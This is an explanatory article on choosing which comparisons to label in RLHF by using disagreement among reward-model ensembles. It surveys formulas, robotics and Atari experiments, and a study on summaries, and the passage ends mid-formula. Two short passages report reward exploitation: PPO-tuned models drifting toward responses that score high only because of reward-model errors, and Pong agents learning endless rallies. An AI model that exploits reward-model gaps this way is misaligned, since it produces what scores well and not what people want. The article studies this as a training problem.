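# Using disagreement among reward models to choose which comparisons people label

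## How comparisons train a reward model and what ensemble disagreement measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements of its responses. A labeler reads a comparison, which is a prompt with two responses, and labels it by picking the better response. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many labeled comparisons to score responses. RLHF then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Each label takes a person's time, so a method that reaches the same quality with fewer labels saves money.

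Active learning is the study of which examples to label when labels are expensive. One of its older ideas is to train several models on the same labels, then request a label for an input on which they disagree. The idea goes back to *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992), whose algorithm looks for an input that half of a committee of models puts in one class and half in the other. In RLHF, the committee is an ensemble of reward models and the input is a comparison. If some members predict that people will prefer one response and others predict the opposite, a label is evidence about which members are wrong. The usual baseline is to pick comparisons at random.

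### From comparisons to a tuned model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual training process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a pretrained language model, which has learned from a very large collection of documents to predict the next piece of text. They fine-tune it on good answers that people wrote. Such answers are expensive, and for qualities like politeness or creativity there is rarely one correct answer. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing one, so developers next collect comparisons.

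The same survey gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The response from the model Flan-T5-XXL is just the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4's response names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source because political positions change. The labeler preferred GPT-4's response.

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with a small network called the reward head. The rest of the language model, called the backbone, turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the reward head turns that list into a single score.

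In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the language model in small steps so that its responses score higher. A penalty keeps the model close to the fine-tuned version it started from. Without the penalty, training can push the model towards responses that people would not like but that score high because of errors in the reward model.

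These stages can also alternate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a general scheme in which the system generates candidate comparisons, obtains labels, refits the reward model, trains further against it and starts again. In this cycle, a selection rule, or acquisition function, determines which candidates go to a labeler.

### The Bradley-Terry model

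A reward model produces scores, while a label is a choice between two responses. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects them. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for the two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of y. The probability that a labeler prefers y is then

p = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 point gives 0.73, a lead of 2.2 points gives 0.90, and each further point adds less.

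Training looks for scores that make the observed labels probable. If y⁺ is the response that the labeler chose and y⁻ the one the labeler rejected, the loss over n labeled comparisons is

loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

A comparison adds 0.11 to the training loss if the reward model gave the chosen response a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on training. The datasets are often large. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses three training sets of roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons.

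The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss. Two ensemble members can therefore make identical predictions about every comparison while their raw scores lie 100 points apart. The variance of their raw scores would then be large without reflecting any disagreement about the comparisons. *RewardUQ* addresses this by adding a term to the loss that keeps scores near zero. Another remedy is to measure disagreement on the predicted probabilities, where any constant added to a member's scores has already cancelled.

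### Direct preference optimization and its implicit reward

Some of the later experiments on language models do without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the tuning stage of RLHF, with its penalty for moving away from a reference model. For any given reward, that problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving this relation for the reward gives

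r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x,

where π is the tuned model and π_ref the reference model. The last term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only their difference. It therefore drops out. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly, using labeled comparisons and no reinforcement learning. This is direct preference optimization (DPO).

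The scaled log-ratio is the implicit reward, which is high for responses that tuning has made more likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and the tuned model is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce y, and half as likely to produce y′. The implicit rewards are then 0.23 and −0.07, and the predicted probability that a labeler prefers y is 0.57. A model tuned with DPO yields the same kind of prediction as a reward model, so the same selection rules apply to it. Measuring disagreement requires several such predictions, and one way to get them is to switch off random parts of the network and recompute the implicit reward each time.

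### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A reward model may predict a probability of 0.5 either because people would split evenly between the two responses or because it was trained on too few similar comparisons. If a prompt asks for a joke and the two responses are about equally funny, about half of a thousand people would choose each. A prediction of 0.5 is then correct, and another label would be as random as a coin toss. The model may also predict 0.5 for two answers to a tax law question because its training data contained almost no comparisons on that subject, even though nearly every competent labeler would choose the same answer. A label on this comparison would correct that prediction and probably the model's predictions for similar questions.

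Uncertainty from real variation in people's choices is aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of data is epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, explains that someone who knew the true probabilities of the outcomes would have no epistemic uncertainty but would still face aleatoric uncertainty. More training data should shrink only the epistemic part, so a selection rule has to target epistemic uncertainty to use labels well.

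The boundary between the two depends on the model's inputs. Extra information can make apparent noise predictable, as *JUCAL* also points out. In RLHF, the obvious missing information is who the labeler is. Liu and colleagues review reward models that include a labeler's reliability or background, since labelers differ in expertise, attention and values. A standard reward model receives none of this information, so if experts and laypeople consistently choose opposite responses, it can only treat the split as random.

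### Three selection rules

Each rule below scores every candidate comparison, and the highest-scoring one goes to a labeler. Suppose an ensemble has K members, member k predicts the probability p_k that the labeler will prefer the first response, and the mean of these predictions is m.

**Least confident prediction.** This rule picks the comparison whose predicted probability lies closest to 0.5. It works with a single reward model, which makes it cheap. The same ranking comes from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For an outcome with probability p the entropy is

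h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0 at certainty. Least confidence doesn't distinguish between sources of uncertainty, so it gives the two jokes and the tax question the same score. Several papers use the name infomax for picking the most uncertain pair, but they measure uncertainty in different ways.

**Variance across members.** Here the number is the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean:

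variance = (1/K) × the sum of (p_k − m)².

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimated epistemic uncertainty as the variance across the ensemble in the predicted probability that a labeler would choose the first of two summaries. In the rest of the discussion, ensemble disagreement means this variance.

**Mutual information.** Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, asked how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, on average over the possible answers. Computing this directly means updating the model for every candidate and every answer it might receive. They avoided the cost by rewriting the quantity as the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which needs only the current predictions. For an ensemble, "the parameters" becomes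 "which member is right", and the number is

mutual information = h(m) − (1/K) × the sum of h(p_k).

Disagreement among the ensemble's reward models is large when their average prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident. Houlsby and colleagues named the method of using this measure to choose what to label Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. They developed it for Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models much smaller than language models, and showed that it can also be applied to pairwise preferences.

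### A worked example with five members

Consider two comparisons, A and B, and an ensemble of five reward models.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Mean prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the mean | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Variance across members | 0 | 0.128 |
| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0.575 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.425 bits |

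Least confidence cannot separate the pairs, because both means are 0.5. For the variance of B, four members differ from the mean by 0.4 and one equals it, which gives 4 × 0.16 / 5 = 0.128. Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K and would report 0.16, but this doesn't change how comparisons rank when the ensemble size is fixed. For the mutual information, four members have an entropy of 0.469 bits and one has 1 bit, so the average is 0.575 bits. Subtracting that from 1 bit, the entropy of the mean prediction, gives about 0.42 bits.

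The variance also separates the total uncertainty into disagreement between members and the randomness that the members predict. A yes-or-no label with probability 0.5 has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In pair B, disagreement accounts for 0.128 of this and predicted randomness for 0.122. In pair A, all 0.25 is predicted randomness.

Bayes' rule also shows how a label would change the ensemble. Each member starts with a weight of 0.2. If the labeler picks the first response in pair B, each member's weight changes in proportion to the probability it gave to that pick. The two members at 0.9 rise to 0.36 each, the two at 0.1 fall to 0.04 each, and the one at 0.5 stays at 0.2. The ensemble's prediction for the pair moves from 0.5 to 0.76. The entropy of the weights drops from 2.32 to 1.90 bits, which is exactly the mutual information. For pair A, either answer leaves all five weights at 0.2.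 Real ensembles train every member further on the new label instead of reweighting them, so the mutual information describes an ideal update and may differ noticeably from what happens in practice.

One published rule wrongly picks comparison A in this example because it chooses the comparison with the highest average entropy across the ensemble members. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this average measures the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and that it favors comparisons in which the two options are nearly equal and people find the choice hardest.

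Variance and mutual information agree on A and B but can rank other pairs differently. Suppose the members predict 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.75 on pair C, and 0.59, 0.59, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.5 on pair D. The variances are almost equal, at 0.0064 and 0.0065, but the mutual information is 0.045 bits for C and only 0.019 for D. This is because a small gap between predictions near certainty is a large difference in odds. In C, the fifth member assigns the less likely answer a probability of 0.25, five times the 0.05 that the others assign. A rule that uses mutual information will therefore send labelers more comparisons on which most members are already confident than a rule that uses variance.

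### How far the measures can be trusted

The case for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is strongest where labels are noisy. Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Selecting points by the entropy of the prediction did poorly on it. So did a committee that only counted votes, because votes don't record how confident each member is. Mutual information did better. But on many of their real datasets, entropy did as well as mutual information, which they took to mean that those datasets contained little noise. For RLHF, this suggests that the advantage of mutual information over least confidence should depend on how often people are almost equally likely to choose either option.

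Combining the entropy of a prediction with ensemble spread may also work better than using either measure alone. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) compares the two for reward models that judge individual steps of a solution, using the spread across several heads on a shared backbone, and reports that they are complementary.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities, and that mutual information is only an estimate of the uncertainty that more data would remove. They checked this on very simple models for which they could compute the right answer. With few observations the estimate could be far off, because it relies on the model's own predictions of future data, which are poor early on. Yet in their active learning experiments,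 choosing data by mutual information still worked better than choosing it by the entropy of the prediction. They explain that mutual information tracks fairly well what the next observation will reveal about the parameters, which is nearly all that is needed to choose the next label. A score of 0.42 bits is therefore better used to rank candidates than to measure how much uncertainty more data would remove.

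Disagreement in an ensemble of reward models reveals missing data only if missing data makes the members differ. The five predictions of 0.5 on pair A could come from models that have correctly learned that people are split, or from models that all lack the same data, and the formulas give zero in both cases. To make the members differ, some developers train whole reward models from different random seeds, and some also give each member a different resample of the labels. Many save computation by training only a set of small heads on one backbone. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting point, so that the heads do not all converge on the same answer.

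### What a selection rule chooses from

The same formula can serve in three different settings, and a saving in one of them need not carry over to the others.

In pool-based selection, the prompts and responses already exist. The rule ranks a fixed set of comparisons and sends the top ones to labelers. It affects only which labels the reward model is trained on, and it can do no better than the best comparisons in the pool. The pool can also run out of comparisons that the models disagree about. Seung and colleagues screened random inputs until one split the committee of models, and found that the search time grew in inverse proportion to the committee's error, so disagreements took longer to find as the models improved. They noted that algorithms that construct a question directly may have an advantage in this situation.

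During online training, the current language model writes new responses, and labelers judge some of them. Ten responses to one prompt give 45 possible pairs, and the selection rule chooses which of these to label. Drawing on new responses keeps the labels relevant as the model changes. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a rule based only on uncertainty can waste labels on behavior the current model would never produce. Some rules therefore select for good responses as well as informative ones. Double Thompson sampling, for example, draws two ensemble members at random and pairs the responses that each scores highest.

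Prompt selection determines which prompts receive labels. If a prompt has one obvious short answer, the model may write nearly the same response ten times, and none of the 45 possible pairs will yield a useful label. To rank prompts, a selection rule needs a single score for each one, such as the disagreement on its most disputed pair. Liu and colleagues describe methods that select prompts and responses together, many of them from optimal experimental design, which evaluates a batch of comparisons together instead of one at a time. They also describe methods that choose the labeler along with the comparison, since the same comparison can be more informative when a more reliable person labels it.

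## Ensemble disagreement in simulated robotics and Atari games

Researchers used ensemble disagreement to choose comparisons for simulated robots and video games about five years before they tried it on language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on eight robotics tasks in a physics simulator and seven Atari games. The agents learned from a reward model, without access to the true reward, such as the game score. The reward model learned from human comparisons. For each comparison, a person watched two clips of an agent's behavior and picked the better one.

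### How the 2017 system chose which clips to show

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. Most labelers were contractors with a short description of the task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot moved to the right, and to settle close cases by how high it was. Labelers could also declare a tie, which trained the reward model towards a probability of 0.5. If they answered that they couldn't tell, the system dropped the pair. An average answer took three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

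The reward model gave a reward to every moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of these rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula turned the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a labeler would prefer one clip to the other. Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula, assuming that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The predicted probability therefore cannot exceed 0.95.

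The ensemble had three members, each trained on its own random resample of the labels. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show, had every member predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs whose predictions varied most across the ensemble. Scoring every possible pair would soon have become too slow, since 1,000 clips make almost 500,000 pairs.

The variance has a simple form if each member just votes for a clip instead of giving a probability. Count a vote for the first clip as 1 and a vote for the second as 0, and let p be the share of members that vote for the first. The mean vote is then p. A share p of the votes lies 1 − p above the mean, and the remaining share 1 − p lies p below it, so

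variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance of the members' votes is 0 when they all agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. Three members cannot split evenly, so every comparison scores either 0 or 0.22. Predictions of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 therefore give the same vote variance as predictions of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, although the variances of the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.18.

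### Where selection helped and where it hurt

With 700 human labels per task, the robotics agents came close to agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari, with 5,500 human labels per game, were more mixed. Christiano and colleagues tested how much the selection rule contributed by running a version of the system that kept the ensemble but picked pairs at random. They ran each robotics task five times with 700 labels and most Atari games three times with 5,500. A program supplied all the labels in this test by choosing whichever clip had the higher true reward.

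Selection by disagreement did worse than random selection on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and wrote that a better one would estimate the value of the information in each label. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving later counted gains in around three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks. Each task had three to five runs, so some of the smaller differences in either direction may be due to chance.

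Another ablation, in which the system collected all its labels at the start of training, gave a clearer result. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agents exploited the gap. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The system needed new labels as the agent's behavior changed, regardless of how it chose which comparisons to label.

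Using fewer labels would also have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for one Atari training run cost about $25. Halving the number of labels would have saved about $18.

Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's thesis at Oxford, used much smaller tasks to test seven possible explanations for the mixed results. One task was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Clarke used an ensemble of five reward models and tried four selection rules, including disagreement and mutual information. None needed significantly fewer labels than random selection. Clarke attributes this to CartPole being too easy, since about 30 labels were enough to solve it and an ensemble trained on so few labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly. The uncertainty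 estimates did help when Clarke filled half of the candidate pool with copies of a single pair. Random selection wasted labels on the copies, while selection by mutual information did about as well as before.

The results were different on a harder task, in which Clarke placed an agent on a four-by-four grid with a goal square and a lava square. About 95% of the clips from an agent moving at random earned no reward or penalty, so a random pair usually gave the reward model no information. Both disagreement and mutual information beat random selection on this task, though Clarke ran only three repeats. On both tasks, mutual information did worse when it chose ten pairs at a time instead of one, because the ten highest-scoring pairs can all contain the same information. For comparison, the 2017 system collected its first Atari labels in a batch of 500.

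Clarke concluded that selection helps when the reward takes many labels to learn and informative clips turn up often enough to be among the candidates. The racing game Enduro does not meet the second condition. An agent that explores at random almost never passes another car, so even ten times as many candidates may include no example of good driving.

### Disagreement sampling becomes the default

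Clarke notes that a 2018 follow-up to the original system omitted active selection. Later control research used it again. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained simulated robots with an ensemble of three reward models and a scripted labeler. Their method has the agent explore on its own before it receives any labels, and recalculates the rewards of all past experience whenever the reward model changes. They compared random selection with selection by ensemble disagreement and by the entropy of the predicted probability.

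Selecting comparisons by disagreement or by entropy beat random selection on Quadruped, a four-legged robot learning to walk, but neither helped on the simpler Walker and Cheetah robots. Six tasks with a robot arm showed the same pattern. The selection rule made little difference to closing a drawer or opening a window, while disagreement and entropy generally did better than random selection on the four harder tasks, which included opening a door and pressing a button. This fits Clarke's view that selection helps little when a task is easy to learn. Disagreement did not clearly outperform entropy, and Lee and colleagues used entropy as the default in PEBBLE. They kept disagreement for their reimplementation of the 2017 method.

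*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, switched to disagreement sampling for every method it compared. Its simulated labelers make mistakes, skip pairs or declare ties. In a test of several selection rules on Quadruped, disagreement and entropy again performed best. Rules that made the labeled pairs as varied as possible did no better than random selection and took longer to run.

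*B-Pref* reports that when the labeler could declare ties, disagreement and entropy picked more tied pairs than the other rules, but the agents earned higher rewards. This result bears on the worry that uncertain pairs are often near-ties, whose labels teach little. A declared tie teaches the reward model that two clips are worth the same. If the labeler must choose one clip, the answer is close to a coin toss, and it takes many such answers to establish that the clips are equal.

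Two later papers, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), use disagreement sampling in all their experiments. They draw clips at random from the agent's stored experience, then keep the pairs with the largest variance in predicted preference across the ensemble. Both justify this choice on the grounds that it reliably led to the best policies among the sampling methods in *B-Pref*. The evidence above is less uniform, since PEBBLE showed no gain on the easier tasks. Because both papers use the same selection rule in every experiment, they provide no new measurement of what it contributes.

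Disagreement can also guide what the agent does. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent earns a bonus at each step based on the variance of the ensemble members' predicted rewards, which leads it to seek out situations where they disagree. This should help with the problem Clarke raised about Enduro, because a selection rule can only pick clips of things the agent has done.

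### Five uncertainty estimates and a test on human labels

Zhou and Biyik (2026) made a much broader comparison with random selection in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, using twelve control tasks with walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. For each task, they had a pool of 150,000 pairs of clips, started with 8 labels, and could request 60 more. Their simulated labeler gave the wrong answer on roughly 5 to 15% of pairs. They scored each reward model by how well it predicted the labels of 3,000 other pairs.

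They compared five ways of estimating uncertainty:

- **Deep ensemble:** five networks with different random starting points.
- **Dropout:** one network that makes many predictions, each with a different random part switched off.
- **Laplace approximation:** a bell-shaped distribution fitted around the weights of one trained network.
- **Last-layer sampling:** many plausible versions of the network's final layer, with the earlier layers fixed.
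- **PreferenceEKF:** their own method, which describes the whole network with only 200 numbers and keeps a bell-shaped distribution over them. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the distribution after each label.

Each method ran with both random selection and selection by mutual information, over twelve random seeds. The gain below is the difference in average performance over the course of labeling. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if selection had no effect.

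| Uncertainty estimate | Gain over random selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained the most from active selection, but PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher on average when both methods used it. Active selection raised PreferenceEKF's average score by only 0.01, which implies that PreferenceEKF with randomly chosen labels beat the ensemble with actively chosen ones by about 0.04. PreferenceEKF had part of its lead from the start, since it often made much better predictions than the other methods after the 8 starting labels.

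The selection rule mattered too. Zhou and Biyik repeated the experiment with entropy and with disagreement, which they defined as the variance of the members' votes. Under either rule, the two best methods, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling, did no better with active selection than with random. On one pen-twirling task and one maze, disagreement made PreferenceEKF much worse. Unlike votes, mutual information depends on how confident each sampled model is, which may explain some of the difference.

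Zhou and Biyik trained agents on the reward models from the five active methods, and the agents performed about equally well, so better predictions of labels did not clearly lead to better behavior. Label savings measured on the reward model may therefore overstate the savings for someone who only cares about the final agent.

All the tests against random selection so far used simulated labelers. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on human labels, but they tested random selection only with labels from a program. Zhou and Biyik also ran their five methods on crowd-sourced human labels for the twelve tasks, and **no active variant beat random selection**. None of the reward models predicted these labels well, however the comparisons were chosen. Zhou and Biyik think the likely cause is that the crowd workers had different preferences, while the methods assume a single labeler, but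 they did not test this explanation. If it is right, much of the uncertainty was aleatoric for these reward models.

### Reward networks trained from scratch

The reward networks in most of these experiments were tiny compared with language models. In the 2017 robotics tasks, each had two layers of 64 units. Such a network starts with random weights, so everything it learns about the task comes from the labels. Many different settings of the weights fit a few hundred labels equally well, and ensemble members with different starting weights tend to reach different settings. Their predictions then match on the clips that people have labeled but can differ on unfamiliar ones, and the selection rule relies on those differences.

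Zhou and Biyik also tested a case closer to language models. For tasks in which the reward model takes images as input, they started with an image network pretrained to recognize photographs and added a small reward head. They fine-tuned the whole model on 150 labels, then froze the image network for PreferenceEKF and tracked uncertainty only in the head. The benefit of active selection varied across the three tasks, although PreferenceEKF improved somewhat overall.

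Reward models for language usually start from a base model that already contains most of what they need. If every member of an ensemble starts as a copy of the same base model, only the reward head starts from random values. Gleave and Irving suspect this is why their ensemble of language reward models did not beat random selection. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, they conjecture that a reward model has to stay close to its base model to benefit from what the base model has learned, but that members that all stay close to the same base model are too similar for their disagreement to reveal much.

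## An ensemble that did not beat random selection on summaries

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving fine-tuned a language model while actively choosing which comparisons people label, using summaries of Reddit posts. They knew of no earlier work that had done this. The possible savings were much larger than in the Atari experiments, where 5,000 labels cost about $36. They calculated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work.

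They took all their labels from an OpenAI project that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Labelers in that project read a post and picked the better of two summaries.

### How the members differed from one another

Every member of the ensemble started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher. Gleave and Irving gave each copy its own randomly initialized reward head, then fine-tuned the whole network. Their main model had 417 million parameters.

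The members also learned from different labels. For each member and each label, a coin toss decided whether the label counted twice or not at all, and the result stayed fixed for the rest of training. Each member therefore learned from about 2,048 of the 4,096 labels, and any two members had about 1,024 in common.

This let the members differ in every layer. Many later ensembles use small heads on one frozen backbone, which can differ only in how they use the backbone's output.

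### The selection test

The pool held 92,858 comparisons that people had already labeled. At each step the system drew 16 of them at random, a selection rule chose one, and the system revealed that comparison's label. This continued until the model had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving compared random selection with least confidence, with variance across the ensemble's members, and with a form of Thompson sampling that drew one member at random and took the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. They ran each rule with five random seeds and measured how often the resulting model agreed with human labels on 50,719 other comparisons. They do not state how many members the ensemble had in this test.

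No rule did significantly better than random selection. This was also true with 1,024 labels and when Gleave and Irving tested the models on summaries of news articles.

The failure of Thompson sampling is the least surprising. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) presents it as a way to balance learning against getting good results now. A system talking to users needs that balance, but nobody benefits when a good summary comes up in a fixed pool. *Optimal Exploration is no harder than Thompson Sampling* (Li, Jamieson and Jain, 2023) notes that the method is suboptimal when learning is the only goal. Another problem is that the 16 comparisons usually concern different posts. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same post, so training does little to make scores comparable between posts.

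Gleave and Irving suggest that least confidence failed because of aleatoric uncertainty, which they believe varies a lot between pairs of summaries and is often large enough to hide the epistemic uncertainty. Variance should avoid this problem, so its failure is the most important of the three.

### How large a gain the test could have detected

Gleave and Irving also trained reward models on all the labels. The table shows how often these models agreed with human labelers, with 95% confidence intervals over five seeds. Random guessing would agree with the labelers 50% of the time.

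| Parameters | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 60.7% ± 2.1 | 58.7% ± 3.6 |
| 417 million | 61.8% ± 3.0 | 61.4% ± 5.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 64.8% ± 1.6 | 65.9% ± 3.3 |

The 417-million-parameter model was only about 12 points better than guessing, even with more than twenty times as many labels as in the selection test. Its results also varied between seeds, with an interval of ±3.0 points from five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If runs with 4,096 labels vary as much, two selection rules with five runs each must differ by about 3.5 points for the difference to be significant.

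A gain of 3.5 points would be large for a selection rule. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of labels raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points. A rule that halved the number of labels needed would therefore raise accuracy by about 1.1 points for the same number of labels, and a gain of 3.5 points would require each selected label to be as useful as about nine random ones. This estimate is rough, because the 1.1-point figure comes from training sets of 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and early labels may add more. Still, the benefit of a rule that halved the labels needed could easily have gone unnoticed in this experiment.

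### Checking the uncertainty estimates against an oracle

Gleave and Irving considered three explanations for the result. Ensemble disagreement might be a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The estimate might be good, but the selection rule might use it poorly. Or all the comparisons might be about equally informative, in which case no rule could do much better than random selection.

Human labels are not enough to check the uncertainty estimates directly. If the ensemble gives a summary a 60% chance and the labeler picks the other one, the prediction may still have been exactly right. So Gleave and Irving built a setting in which they knew the true probabilities:

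1. They trained one reward model, the oracle, on all the human labels.
2. They drew new labels for part of the data from the oracle's predictions. If the oracle gave the first summary a probability of 0.7, the new label favored it with probability 0.7.
3. They trained an ensemble on these new labels.
4. For each comparison, they measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's, and how much the members disagreed.

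They measured the error as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Then they ranked all comparisons by error and by disagreement, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean disagreement among the members always rose with the ensemble's error, and 0 would mean the two were unrelated.

The correlation rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42, the highest value in any of the tests. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variance in the error ranking. Larger models had modestly higher correlations. Giving the members different labels also seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

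The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of being chosen, people chose that summary about 70% of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation. A model that predicted 0.6 for every comparison and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions wouldn't show where more labels would help.

Gleave and Irving concluded that the result was largely due to poor uncertainty estimates. They doubted that the selection rule was the whole problem, because selecting by variance had worked in the 2017 experiments on robots and Atari games. That argument is fairly weak, since selecting by variance did worse than random selection on some of those tasks.

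The oracle test also distinguishes between the explanations less clearly than it might seem. *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, a comparison of uncertainty measures on chemical data, warns against expecting even good estimates to reach a rank correlation of 1 with actual error. High uncertainty makes a large error more likely, but the prediction can still be right by luck.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and are typically twice as large on half of the comparisons as on the other half. Even an uncertainty estimate that identified the two halves perfectly would have a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the size of the error, because many comparisons from the uncertain half would have small errors by chance. If every comparison were equally uncertain, the correlation would be zero for any estimate.

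A correlation of 0.36 might come from a poor estimate, or from a good estimate on data where uncertainty varies little. In the second case, the comparisons would be about equally informative. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that the choice of dataset can affect both the quality of the estimates and how well random selection performs. The rise from 0.25 to 0.36 as members were added to the ensemble shows that at least the small ensembles gave imperfect estimates.

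### The conjecture about a shared base model

Gleave and Irving suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poor because all the members stayed close to one pretrained model. If so, the members may also have kept the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes matter more here than similar predictions do. A member's error on a comparison can be split into a part that all members share and a part of its own. The variance across members measures only the second part. With many members, the individual errors largely cancel in the average prediction, leaving mostly the shared error, which may be unrelated to the variance. If the only difference were smaller individual errors, so that every variance shrank by a factor of ten, the comparisons would keep the same ranking and the same ones would go to labelers.

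Gleave and Irving measured the accuracy of each selection rule, the calibration of the predictions and the correlation between disagreement and error. They never built an ensemble from different pretrained models, so they could not measure the effect of sharing a base model. The small effect of giving members different labels fits their conjecture, because new labels might not undo mistakes that come from pretraining. It would also fit other causes, such as mistakes that any model of this size and design tends to make.

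Irving was cautious about the conjecture in a podcast interview a few months later, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). He called the paper a partial negative result and said it was "a bit confounded by starting with the same model", but he was not confident that this was the only reason. He also said that he and Gleave had taken a while to work out how to define the two kinds of uncertainty, which left less time to improve the results.

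Research on image models supports part of the mechanism. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights make similar mistakes and end up with similar weights, while models trained from random starting points make different mistakes. The pattern may be looser for language. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuning one pretrained language model can lead to a few distinct solutions. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) later found that reward models disagree more when they come from different pretraining runs, which also gives the conjecture some support.

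### Would another setup have given a different answer?

The labels in this dataset are noisy. According to Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Mussmann and Liang (2018) show how noise limits the value of least confidence in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*. They study logistic regression, a simple classifier, in which the information from a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the two answers. Least confidence picks examples close to the maximum of 0.25, so for a large number of labels

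labels needed with random selection / labels needed with least confidence ≈ 0.25 / average of p(1 − p).

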